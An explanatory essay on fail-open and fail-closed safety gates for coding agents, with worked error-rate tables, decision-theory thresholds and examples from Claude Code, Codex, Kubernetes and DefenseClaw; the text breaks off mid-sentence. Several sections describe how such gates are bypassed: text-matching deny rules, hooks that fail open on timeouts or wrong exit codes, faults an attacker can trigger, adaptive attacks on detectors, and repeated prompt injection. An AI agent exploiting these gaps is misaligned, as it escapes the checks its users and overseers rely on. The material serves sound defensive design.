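# Fail-open and fail-closed safety gates: weighing recall against bypasses

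## Safety gates and the errors they make

A safety gate checks a proposed action, file or message before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a second opinion. Spam filters are safety gates, and so is a bank officer who has to countersign large transfers. Any gate can make two kinds of error, blocking things that the policy permits and allowing things that it forbids. How often it makes the second kind depends a good deal on how it is designed to handle cases it does not recognise, which has little to do with how sophisticated the check is.

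Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has a gate that checks shell commands before they run. A coding agent is a language model that writes software and operates a computer by issuing shell commands, which are lines of text that tell the machine to run a program, such as one that lists or deletes files. In Manual mode, the gate compares the text of each proposed command with rules set by the user or the user's employer. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule holds it until a person answers yes or no, and an allow rule lets it run. The gate checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule.

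A single line can chain several commands, so the gate splits the line and checks each part. It lets the line run without a prompt only if every part qualifies, and blocks the whole line if any part matches a deny rule. The gate also has a built-in list of read-only commands, such as those that list a folder or search a file, which it mostly lets run without a prompt. It asks a person if it cannot fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. OpenAI's *Rules* describes much the same scheme for Codex, a rival agent, with the verdicts allow, prompt and forbidden. Codex applies the strictest matching rule, and when a script uses shell features that it cannot safely split, it applies the rules to the whole script.

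Most new interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode instead of Manual mode. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the person. The user's rules still apply first, with some exceptions, and most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder still pass without review. The classifier reviews the rest, mainly shell commands and network requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's own commentary, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking a person.

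### Counting the errors

To measure such a gate, someone has to label a batch of commands as dangerous or harmless under the policy, without seeing the gate's verdicts, and then count how many of each kind it blocked and allowed. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix. In Anthropic's early figures, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own employees' sessions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. Filling in the table also requires knowing how common dangerous commands are. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous and that 100,000 commands reach the gate.

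| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| Total | 483 | 99,517 | 100,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous, is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the gate itself recognises as dangerous, 83 of 100, or 83%. The false-block rate is the share of harmless cases that the gate stops, 400 of 99,900, or 0.4%. Precision is the share of blocked cases that are dangerous, 83 of 483, or about 17%. Roughly five in six blocked cases are therefore harmless, even though the gate blocks very few of the harmless cases it checks.

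The gate correctly lets through 99.6% of harmless cases unaided, which is its recall on harmless cases. Its recall on harmful cases is 83%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure as the gate's recall, so the term is only informative when the class is specified. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because this gate gives the right verdict 99.58% of the time, while a gate that allowed everything would score 99.9%.

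The two error rates and precision behave differently when the traffic changes. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical treatment of gates for AI agents, defines the miss rate and the false-alarm rate as conditional probabilities: the chance that the judge raises no flag given that the case violates the policy, and the chance that it raises one given that the case does not. Neither definition contains the base rate. Precision does. With base rate *b*, recall on dangerous cases *r* and false-block rate *f*,

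precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* rises from 0.1% to 1%, the same gate's precision rises from 17% to 68%. Precision measured on a test set that is half attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where attacks are rare.

To interpret a recall figure, readers need to know where the dangerous cases came from as well as which class it covers. The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions, a sample small enough to fit a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The same classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of the system, a recall of about 94%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test in which auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands planted in a coding exercise, or 89%. All three results measure recall on dangerous cases for one product within a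 single year. The last test fills in only the top row of the table because it reports no verdicts on harmless commands, so precision can't be calculated from it.

The table has no column for held cases because the classifier normally either blocks or allows a command. A gate that can also hold commands needs a third column, and its entries are easy to misread. If the gate holds a dangerous command only because it could not parse the text, the case counts against recall because the gate did not recognise the danger, even though the command has not run. A held harmless command lowers recall on harmless cases because it did not get through unaided.

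### Failing open and failing closed

The terms "fail-open" and "fail-closed" come from physical engineering, where they describe valves. In a common design, compressed air moves the valve against a large spring. If the air supply fails, the spring pushes the valve either open (fail-open) or shut (fail-closed). According to *Valve Failure Modes*, a textbook page on industrial instruments, an engineer should choose between the two based on the hazards of the process, ahead of habit or convenience. Its example is a valve that feeds coolant to a large engine. This valve should fail open, because failing closed would overheat the engine, while failing open would only make it run a little cool and waste some fuel. The engineer then sets up the sensor, controller and signal converter so that a broken wire at any of them also drives the valve open.

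Whether a gate should fail open or fail closed depends on what it is for. An electric lock on an office fire exit should release when the power fails, but a vault lock should stay locked.

The labels also cover only certain kinds of failure. *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?* (2020), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes an accident at a chemical reactor with a fail-open cooling valve. The valve was designed to open if it lost air or power. It had both, but a mechanical linkage broke, and the valve stayed shut while the control screen showed it fully open. The reactor heated up until the emergency system dumped its contents into a containment pit, with a release to the environment but no injuries.

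Software engineers adopted these terms but made them less neutral. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "failing open" as a defect in which a product responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than necessary, such as the weakest available encryption or the most permissive access rule. According to the entry, products are usually designed this way to keep things working and to reduce administration and support costs.

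A safety gate can fail by missing a dangerous action as well as by crashing. It fails open if it allows actions it missed or could not check, and fails closed if it blocks or holds them. Claude Code's auto mode does both. It fails closed when the server that reviews actions returns no verdict, because the check timed out or the reply arrived garbled, and Claude Code denies the action. It fails open when the classifier wrongly passes a dangerous command, which then runs. Calling auto mode "fail-closed" therefore describes only part of its behavior.

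MITRE's entry cites a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, which sets out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of the two that apply directly to gates is fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it. In practice, this means listing what may pass (an allowlist) rather than what may not (a denylist). Saltzer and Schroeder favor this approach because its mistakes are easier to notice. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission will probably refuse someone who should have been let in, and that person will complain. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let in someone who should have been kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

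Complete mediation, the other principle, requires that every access to every object be checked, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier decision, because the authority behind it may have changed since. Claude Code's "don't ask again" button saves such a decision, and for a shell command the saved rule applies to later sessions in the same repository. The setting that skips permission prompts altogether is a larger exception to complete mediation, because a gate can't stop an action that bypasses it, however high its recall. Shortly before auto mode became the default, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with that setting on.

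### Soundness and transparency

Error rates describe how a gate performed on a particular sample. Computer scientists who study enforcement also use two properties, soundness and transparency, which a gate has only if they hold for every input. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) required both of any mechanism that polices a running program. Soundness means that everything the outside world can observe obeys the policy. Transparency means that behaviour that already obeyed the policy keeps its meaning.

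Write *g*(*x*) for the verdict of gate *g* on input *x*. Then:

- *g* is sound if, for every dangerous *x* within the stated assumptions, *g*(*x*) ≠ allow.
- *g* is transparent if, for every harmless *x*, *g*(*x*) = allow.

A gate can easily be sound by blocking everything, or transparent by allowing everything. Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement "conservative" when it guarantees soundness but not necessarily transparency, and they note that a mechanism can meet that standard by outputting nothing. Achieving both properties is hard because the gate must distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones exactly as the policy does.

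Whether that is feasible depends on the policy. Ray uses the example of an imaginary assistant that sends emails and moves money. One of its policies caps the total it may transfer to any one recipient in a day. A program can enforce this exactly by keeping a running sum for each recipient. But *x* then has to include the transfer history as well as the proposed transfer, since the payment that exceeds the cap may look just like the one before it. Another policy forbids emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. Deciding whether a paragraph contains personal information requires interpreting its meaning, so the gate has to rely on a fallible judge and has the same two error rates as that judge.

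Soundness also differs from high recall on dangerous cases. A gate that holds every command for a person, and recognises none of them as dangerous, has a recall of zero but is sound. Blocking all 1,053 planted commands would have been an excellent score for the classifier, but it would not have proved the classifier sound, because the definition covers inputs that nobody has yet tried. The definition also applies only "within the stated assumptions", much as the cooling valve's label did. Ligatti and colleagues list ways in which the assumptions can fail. For instance, the monitor may be unable to observe some actions, or the program it watches may corrupt it.

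"Sound" has more than one meaning in the literature on program analysis. According to Smaragdakis (2016), a sound dynamic analysis (one that watches a program run) typically means one that warns only of true bugs, whereas a sound static analysis (one that examines the code without running it) catches all bugs. For gates, the first meaning would be about precision, and the second would be that nothing dangerous gets past. A sound gate is sound in roughly the second sense. An article in Communications of the ACM describes how people who are sure they understand soundness and completeness soon get confused over examples, and it treats talk of "true positives" and "false negatives" as a sign that the conversation has gone wrong.

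### Random misses, systematic misses and bypasses

The 17 dangerous commands in the "allowed" cell of the table above all affect recall equally, though they may be different kinds of events.

Suppose a classifier's answers vary a little from run to run, and it flags a certain deletion command 19 times out of 20. The one miss is random, in that nothing about the command predicts it, and the classifier would probably flag the same command on the next attempt.

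A miss is systematic when its cause recurs. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), the agent decides to overwrite the project's shared history, and the classifier treats the request as permission to do so. The agent is trying to help, and no attacker is involved. But the next vague request may well produce the same error, and Anthropic found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed it without doing more harm than good.

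A bypass is a kind of dangerous input that the gate allows and that can be repeated at will. It need not involve a model or chance. For example, deny rules in Claude Code match the text of a command as the agent wrote it, so they don't match the same program invoked in a different form. Anthropic's documentation warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". In Manual mode, the unmatched command may still be sent to a person for review, in which case the gate has held it and there is no bypass. If another rule or the permission mode lets the command run, there is a bypass, and it does much more harm than a random miss because it works every time. Anthropic recommends using a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach regardless of how the command is written.

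## Where a missed case goes

Every gate misses some cases, so its designer has to decide in advance what will happen to them. The simplest kind of gate checks a command against a list of forbidden patterns, or uses a model to judge whether it looks dangerous. It blocks the command if the check finds danger and runs it otherwise. It therefore runs commands it has no information about as well as commands there is good reason to think are harmless.

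A three-way gate keeps them apart by taking each command through three steps:

1. If the command matches something known to be dangerous, block it.
2. If it matches something known to be harmless, run it.
3. If it matches neither, hold it for the backstop, which is the person or second check that decides held cases.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete the user's home folder, list the files in a folder, and start a program the gate's author has never heard of. Both designs block the deletion and allow the listing. The unknown program matches nothing in either gate, so the gate that checks for danger lets it run, while the three-way gate holds it.

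### Gates H and L

In an invented example, two gates each receive the same 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous. Gate H (high recall) looks for danger and allows any command in which it finds none. Gate L (low recall) is a three-way gate.

| | H, dangerous | H, harmless | L, dangerous | L, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| Held | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3,960 |
| Run unreviewed | 5 | 9,850 | 0 | 5,940 |
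| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 |

H recognises 95% of the dangerous commands and 99.5% of the harmless ones, while L recognises only 80% and 60%. Yet H runs five dangerous commands without review and L runs none, because the 20 that L misses go to the backstop, along with 3,960 harmless commands that it also fails to recognise.

Swapping the defaults in the last step would greatly change both results. If L ran whatever it could not place, 20 dangerous commands would run, far worse than H. If H held whatever it did not recognise as dangerous, no dangerous command would run unreviewed, but it would hold 9,855 commands because it cannot recognise harmless ones.

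A gate that fails closed therefore needs good recall on harmless cases to be tolerable. Raising L's recall on dangerous commands from 80% to 95% would reduce the 3,980 commands it holds by only 15, while raising its recall on harmless commands from 60% to 90% would reduce them by 2,970. About one in 199 held commands is dangerous, half the rate in the traffic as a whole.

L's zero counts only dangerous commands that run unreviewed, and a reviewer may still approve some of the 20. It also assumes that every command L classifies as harmless is harmless, which would be false if one entry on its list were too broad.

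### Allowlists and denylists

H uses only a denylist, while L uses a denylist at step 1 and an allowlist at step 2. L fails closed because it holds any command that matches neither list. Without the denylist, it would hold the 80 dangerous commands it now blocks, and without the allowlist, it would hold 9,920 commands. No dangerous command would run unreviewed in either case. The lists only reduce the reviewer's work, and the allowlist reduces it far more than the denylist does.

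A denylist lets a newly installed program run until someone thinks to forbid it, while an allowlist blocks it until someone thinks to permit it. Nobody can consider every program in a large system, so some will always be missing from both lists.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own coding agent that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent's domain rules start from an allowlist, and a rule that names one host matches only that host. But an administrator can add an allow rule consisting of a single asterisk, which matches every public host that no other rule denies. That turns the allowlist into a denylist, and OpenAI recommends narrower rules.

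A denylist can be useful in a system that fails closed, provided that a later check covers the commands it doesn't block. Claude Code lets users write hooks, which are custom checks that run at set points, such as just before the agent uses a tool. One example in Anthropic's documentation blocks recursive, forced deletions. It doesn't approve other commands, which still go through the ordinary permission rules and may need a person's approval. H has the same kind of list but no later check.

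Pixis' *Command safety classifier* describes a gate in a coding assistant that sorts shell commands by their effects, such as reading, writing or using the network. It runs read-only commands without asking, and Pixis says these make up 95% of all commands but gives no measurement. If L recognised 95% of its harmless commands, it would hold 495 of them instead of 3,960. If a user switches the Pixis classifier off, every shell command needs approval, even one that only reports the state of a project. A three-way gate behaves the same way when both its lists are empty.

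### Rejection as a third verdict

Pattern recognition researchers have studied the third verdict for more than half a century under the name "rejection". The word is confusing here because a classifier that rejects a case declines to answer, which for a safety gate means holding the case rather than blocking it.

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) gave a rule for trading a recognition system's error rate against its rejection rate. The system answers if the probability of the most likely class for an input is at least 1 − *t*, for some threshold *t*, and rejects the input otherwise. No other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections.

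If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *d*, then answering has an expected loss of 1 − *m*(*x*), and rejecting is better whenever 1 − *m*(*x*) exceeds *d*. The best threshold *t* is therefore *d*. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) describe rejection as a third decision that expresses doubt. They give the example of diagnosing a tumour, where a mistake is grave and a reliable answer requires an expert.

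A safety gate needs two thresholds, because its two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Let *p* be the probability that a command is dangerous. Running it costs *pC*ₘ on average, where *C*ₘ is the cost of letting a dangerous command run. Blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*C*_f, where *C*_f is the cost of a false block. Holding it costs *h*, the price of a review, if the reviewer always decides correctly. So long as the first threshold below is lower than the second, the cheapest policy is:

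- run the command if *p* < *h*/*C*ₘ;
- block it if *p* > 1 − *h*/*C*_f;
- hold it in between.

If a review counts as a loss of 1, a false block as 5 and an allowed dangerous command as 1,000, the gate should send a person any command that has a 0.1% to 80% chance of being dangerous. That includes a command that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

All this assumes that the gate's estimate of *p* is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds help when the estimates are somewhat off, but they do little about a dangerous command whose estimated *p* is close to zero, because the gate still runs it. Giving H an "unsure" band would therefore not make it fail closed, because the band would catch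 only those of its five misses that scored near the threshold. L holds any command that matches nothing on its lists, whether or not the command looks suspicious.

Machine-learning researchers now mostly call the subject selective classification. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions. One of them, *f*, gives an answer for each input. The other, written here as *s*, equals 1 where the answer stands and 0 where the classifier abstains. Two numbers then describe its performance:

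coverage = E[*s*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) *s*(*x*)] / E[*s*(*x*)]

Here E is the average over all cases, *y* is the true class, and ℓ is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is thus the share of cases the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. Moving the confidence threshold changes both numbers, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. A designer can also set the highest tolerable risk first, then look for the selection function with the greatest coverage that stays within that risk with high confidence.

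The curve is still in everyday use. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of abstention in scientific reasoning, reports the area under it and the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. The area is useful for comparing models, but a deployed gate runs at one threshold, so its owner learns more from the risk at that threshold.

H answers all 10,000 cases and makes 55 errors, so its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 0.55%. L answers 6,020 cases without an error, so its coverage is 60.2% and its risk is zero. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points out that selective risk measures "silent" failures, since it counts only answers that the system accepted. That measure is still too broad for a gate, because 50 of H's errors are false blocks, which the user is likely to notice at once, and the standard formula gives them the same weight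 as the five dangerous commands that ran. A gate that blocked no harmless commands and let 50 dangerous ones run would have a risk of 0.50%, slightly better than H's.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends evaluation metrics that accept other loss functions. For a safety gate, a natural choice is to set the loss ℓ to 1 only when a dangerous case runs. H then scores 0.05%, the gate that let 50 dangerous commands run scores 0.5%, and L stays at zero.

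### When the check itself breaks

A gate can also fail to reach a verdict because the check times out, crashes, can't parse its input or finishes without deciding. These faults are weak evidence about whether the command is dangerous, so the outcome depends on a default that somebody set earlier. Defaults differ between current products, and sometimes between parts of the same product.

Timeouts are the simplest case. Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, can send each proposed change to an outside check called an admission webhook. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the system waits 10 seconds for a reply unless the operator sets another limit between 1 and 30 seconds. If no reply arrives in time, it applies a failure policy that either rejects the change ("Fail", the default) or lets it continue ("Ignore").

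When a Claude Code hook times out before a tool call, it fails open. Claude Code discards the hook's output, and the call continues to the ordinary permission rules. Anthropic tells users not to "count on a stalled hook to act as a gate". The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, however, denies an action when no verdict arrives.

A crashed hook also fails open by default. Claude Code reads a hook's decision mainly from its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Zero means the hook ran normally, and 2 means it blocks the action. With any other number, Claude Code reports an error and goes ahead with the action, unless the hook also printed a valid decision. The conventional code for failure on Unix systems is 1, so it is easy to write a script that returns 1 to refuse an action and lets it through by mistake. A hook with a mistyped file path also lets the action through,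 because the hook never runs.

Recent versions of Claude Code have a setting, `onFailure`, that makes a failed hook block the action instead of allowing it. It works for hooks that run a command or call a web address, but not for commands that run in the background. Anthropic suggests testing it by leaving the hook's script missing and asking for a harmless directory listing. If the setting works, Claude Code blocks the listing.

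Installing seemingly unrelated software can even switch a guard's default from failing closed to failing open. On Windows, if Claude Code can't find Git Bash, a Unix-style shell, some hooks block the action by default when they fail. Once someone installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds the shell, the same hooks let the action through when they fail.

Input that the gate can't parse gets stricter treatment. A user can attach a filter to a hook so that it runs only for certain commands, but when Claude Code can't determine which commands a line contains, it runs the hook regardless of the filter. Pixis refuses any command whose program its classifier can't identify in advance. It also refuses, with a stated reason, whenever the classifier itself fails, on the principle that the gate must never allow too much, even if it asks too often as a result. Claude Code is less strict about malformed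 hook replies, and by default lets the action go ahead unless the hook also returned the blocking code.

A missing verdict is harder to spot than a crash, because the check appears to have worked. When a hook exits with zero and prints nothing, Claude Code treats the run as a success with no decision. It does the same if the hook prints plain text, so a script that prints "deny" without the required format doesn't deny anything. Setting `onFailure` to block doesn't help, since neither case counts as a failure.

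DefenseClaw, a guard for coding agents from Cisco, fails open for several of these faults. Its hooks send each proposed action to a separate program, the gateway, which returns a verdict. Cisco's *Fail modes* distinguishes an unreachable gateway from one that returns an unusable answer, such as malformed data or a reply with no action. By default, the hook allows the action in both cases and prints a warning. Cisco argues that disabling a developer's tool because the gateway restarted is worse than a brief gap in observability.

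By contrast, a useless answer probably means that someone has misconfigured the gateway, and Cisco notes that blocking would make the mistake impossible to ignore. That is a fair argument for failing closed, but Cisco recommends failing open on laptops, build machines and ordinary production systems. It recommends blocking on useless answers in strict production systems, and blocking on both faults only in regulated systems that serve several customers and where a missed inspection is unacceptable.

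DefenseClaw's configuration also has an older "fail mode" setting for each agent, with a legacy default of "closed". The hook scripts don't read these settings, so an operator who sees "closed" in the file could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the guard fails closed. Breaking the check on purpose, as Anthropic suggests for its hooks, is a more reliable way to find out how it fails.

The backstop can also be missing, because a held command needs someone to review it and users sometimes switch approval prompts off. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that controls prompts separately for five categories of request. When a user turns off the prompts for a category, Codex silently rejects the requests that would have needed one, though it could easily have been designed to approve them.

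Failing closed on a fault creates a small problem because a refusal caused by a timeout looks much like one caused by danger. Kubernetes counts rejections caused by webhook errors separately from real refusals. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second model that reviews Codex's requests. The system reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.

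### When failing open is right

Gatekeeper, a policy checker for Kubernetes, switches its webhook's failure policy from Fail to Ignore. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains that failing closed can cause a deadlock. Suppose an operator deletes every machine in a cluster. Gatekeeper runs on those machines, so it stops too. If the gate fails closed, adding a new machine requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper can't approve anything until it has a machine to run on, so the cluster can't recover on its own.

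More ordinary failures can also do damage. Venafi describes an outage during the upgrade of a cluster on Google's Kubernetes service. One of the cluster's control servers had to make a routine update to a settings object to pass a health check, but the update timed out because the policy webhook acting as the gate was not responding. The server crashed repeatedly and the upgrade halted. Healthy machines in the cluster then had trouble reporting their status, so Google's automatic repair system began to recreate them.

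Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation* concludes that webhooks covering every kind of resource should not fail closed. Styra, like Gatekeeper, relies on a later check to find whatever was admitted while the webhook was down. A later check is reasonable for a badly configured resource, which usually stays in place until someone finds and removes it. It is much less useful for a command that deletes files or sends private data to a stranger.

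Whether a gate should fail open or closed depends on which would do less harm if the gate went down and stayed down until someone repaired it. Let *S* be the harm from stopping every case during the outage, and *D* the harm from letting every case through, minus any harm people can detect and undo later. The gate should fail open if *D* is smaller than *S*, and closed otherwise. If *n* cases arrive during the outage, a share *q* of them is dangerous, and each dangerous case does harm *C*, then *D* = *nqC*.

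For a fire exit during a power failure, *S* may include deaths, while *D* is perhaps a theft. For Gatekeeper, *S* may be a cluster that can't recover, and later audits reduce *D*. For a coding agent, *D* is usually larger than *S*. If the agent would issue 200 commands during an hour's outage and 1% of them are dangerous, failing open lets two dangerous commands run, while failing closed means the user loses an hour of the agent's work. Cisco's argument about a gap in observability fits a guard that mainly keeps records, but when the guard is the only thing that would have stopped a deletion, failing open leaves a gap in protection.

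The share *q* is easy to underestimate. It describes only the cases that arrive during the fault, so it equals the ordinary base rate only if faults happen independently of what people send. If a sender can cause the fault, for instance by submitting something that reliably makes the check time out, *q* can approach 100%. A gate that fails open on that fault has a bypass, even if the fault rarely occurs by accident.

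Designers can often make a gate fail closed for some traffic and open for the rest. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses a shop's emergency exit as an example of a safe default, because outsiders can't come in through it but people inside can get out in an emergency. Some electric door locks work this way when they lose power. The door stays locked from the outside, but the inside handle still opens it.

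Software can make similar divisions, with more room for mistakes. Gatekeeper's operators can exempt critical parts of a cluster from the check, but according to its documentation, dependencies are hard to see. For example, a ConfigMap, which normally stores settings, may also serve as the lock used to determine which of several servers is in charge. The update that timed out in Venafi's outage was to a ConfigMap. Operators can instead run several copies of the gate so that it fails less often, though copies in the same rack or on the same power supply may all fail together.

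A gate that fails closed needs a bypass that doesn't depend on the gate. One of Kubernetes' examples gives selected users a "breakglass" permission to skip a webhook. Kubernetes also never sends changes to a webhook's configuration through webhooks, so an administrator can always remove one that has stopped responding. Gatekeeper's emergency procedure relies on this exemption, but it can still fail if another program maintains the webhook, because that program may restore it immediately.

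## Why a bypass costs more than a random miss

A gate that can't hold commands for review has to run or block each one, and the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the usual rule of picking the verdict with the lower expected cost. This can mean acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

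Take *p* (the chance of danger), *C*_f (the cost of a false block) and *C*ₘ (the cost of letting a dangerous command run) from the three-way rule. If correct verdicts cost nothing, blocking is at least as cheap as running when

(1 − *p*)*C*_f ≤ *pC*ₘ,

and collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p* ≥ *C*_f / (*C*_f + *C*ₘ).

If a false block does 5 units of harm and a dangerous command that runs does 1,000, the gate should block any command whose chance of being dangerous is above 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. It should therefore block a command that is 99% likely to be harmless, because the remaining 1% is above that threshold.

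The harm from a wrong decision can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is not. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches about 4%. By the same logic, a gate should be stricter about deleting a production database than about deleting a temporary file, even if the two commands look equally suspicious.

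Like Chow's rule, this one needs accurate probabilities. For classifiers that rank cases correctly but give inaccurate probabilities, Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe trying different thresholds on labelled examples and keeping the one whose errors do the least total harm. Either way, the gate's settings depend on a sample of past cases.

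Elkan also shows how to correct *p* when the base rate changes. Suppose 1% of all commands are dangerous, and a gate gives a particular command a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If the base rate rises to 10%, the odds that this command is dangerous rise elevenfold, *p* becomes about 1.1%, and the gate should now block it. The correction works only if dangerous commands have become more common but otherwise look the same as before.

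That assumption doesn't hold for a bypass. Suppose the gate gives one form of dangerous command a 0.001% probability of being dangerous. The same correction raises this to 0.011%, so the command still runs. But if attackers have all switched to that form, most commands written that way may now be dangerous.

### Inputs chosen to get through

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) define the stationarity assumption as the assumption that the cases a classifier handles in use follow the same distribution as those its designers collected. They argue that it fails for systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors because people change what they send to get past them.

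In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) measured how much more spam a filter misses when a spammer adapts to it. They trained a standard spam filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a mailing list. Before any adaptation, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages and wrongly blocked two legitimate ones. They then simulated a spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked and could alter each spam message within a fixed budget. The filter missed 408 of the 481 spam messages in the scenario least favorable to the spammer and all of them in the most favorable.

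The filter still blocked only two legitimate messages, since the spammer had no control over those. An operator who judged the filter by complaints about lost mail would not have noticed that its recall on spam had dropped from 80% to zero.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated the spammer's changes. In the worst scenario, it missed 93 spam messages, about as many as the original filter had missed before the attack, and blocked no legitimate ones. Building it required knowing what the spammer could change and how hard each change would be, which a real operator can only guess. The spammer's perfect knowledge of the filter was just as artificial. Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, but they then developed efficient methods for learning enough about a simple type of filter to evade it. Keeping a gate's rules secret may slow an attacker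 down, but it's a poor reason to assume nobody will find a bypass.

Recent defences for language models also do better on fixed tests than against attackers who adapt. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built a detector that flags unusual activity inside a model. On one model, it gave a randomly chosen unsafe input a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one about 94% of the time. The team then ran an adaptive attack with 50 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 49, and the detector flagged none of them, although the attacker was trying only to stop the model from refusing, not to evade the detector. Chen and colleagues explain that a detector can rank a fixed set of inputs well and still let an attacker stay below the one threshold it uses in practice.

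The size of the effect varies across other studies. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% for most, although the rates originally reported were near zero for most. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller shift for defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. The study used 40 cases picked for their vulnerability and took the most successful attack on each defence. On one model, average success rose from 21.7% with attacks fixed in advance to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

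All these tests measure what happens when every attacker adapts. A deployed gate usually faces a mix of dangerous cases, only some of which are attacks designed to evade it.

### One discovery, many uses

In *Class Breaks*, Schneier (2017) compares mechanical and electronic door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock doesn't guarantee success with the next. A design flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let someone make a card that opens every door. That person can put the method into software and share it with people who have no skill, who can use it until someone fixes the flaw.

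Schneier likens ordinary failures to burglaries, which hit a few houses in a neighbourhood each year, and flaws of this kind to floods, which hit every house or none. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same gate and each faces one dangerous command. If the gate misses 5% of dangerous commands at random, about 50 companies suffer an incident. If instead the gate never misses at random but has a 5% chance of containing a bypass that attackers know, the expected number of incidents is still 50, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. Schneier also points out that attackers look for the flaw, whereas floods don't adjust to the defences people build.

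An attacker can also exploit random misses by trying repeatedly. If a gate misses 5% of attempts independently, 14 attempts give the attacker about an even chance of getting one through. But the gate blocks most of those attempts, so its owner can set a limit on blocks. With a limit of three blocks in a row, like auto mode's, the attacker's chance falls to 14%. The limit doesn't stop a bypass, which works on the first attempt and so never causes a block.

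Real systems can have both kinds of weakness. VentureBeat reported on prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have reached 79% by the eighth. Success therefore depended heavily on something that stayed the same across attempts. In a constrained coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times.

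### Gates H and L under attack

The invented gates H and L show how a bypass changes the choice between two designs. Of 100 dangerous commands, H runs five, while L blocks 80 and sends 20 to its backstop. Those counts describe ordinary traffic. Now let *a* be the share of dangerous attempts that use a known bypass of H. H misses 5% of the rest and all of the attempts that use the bypass, so the number of dangerous commands it runs is

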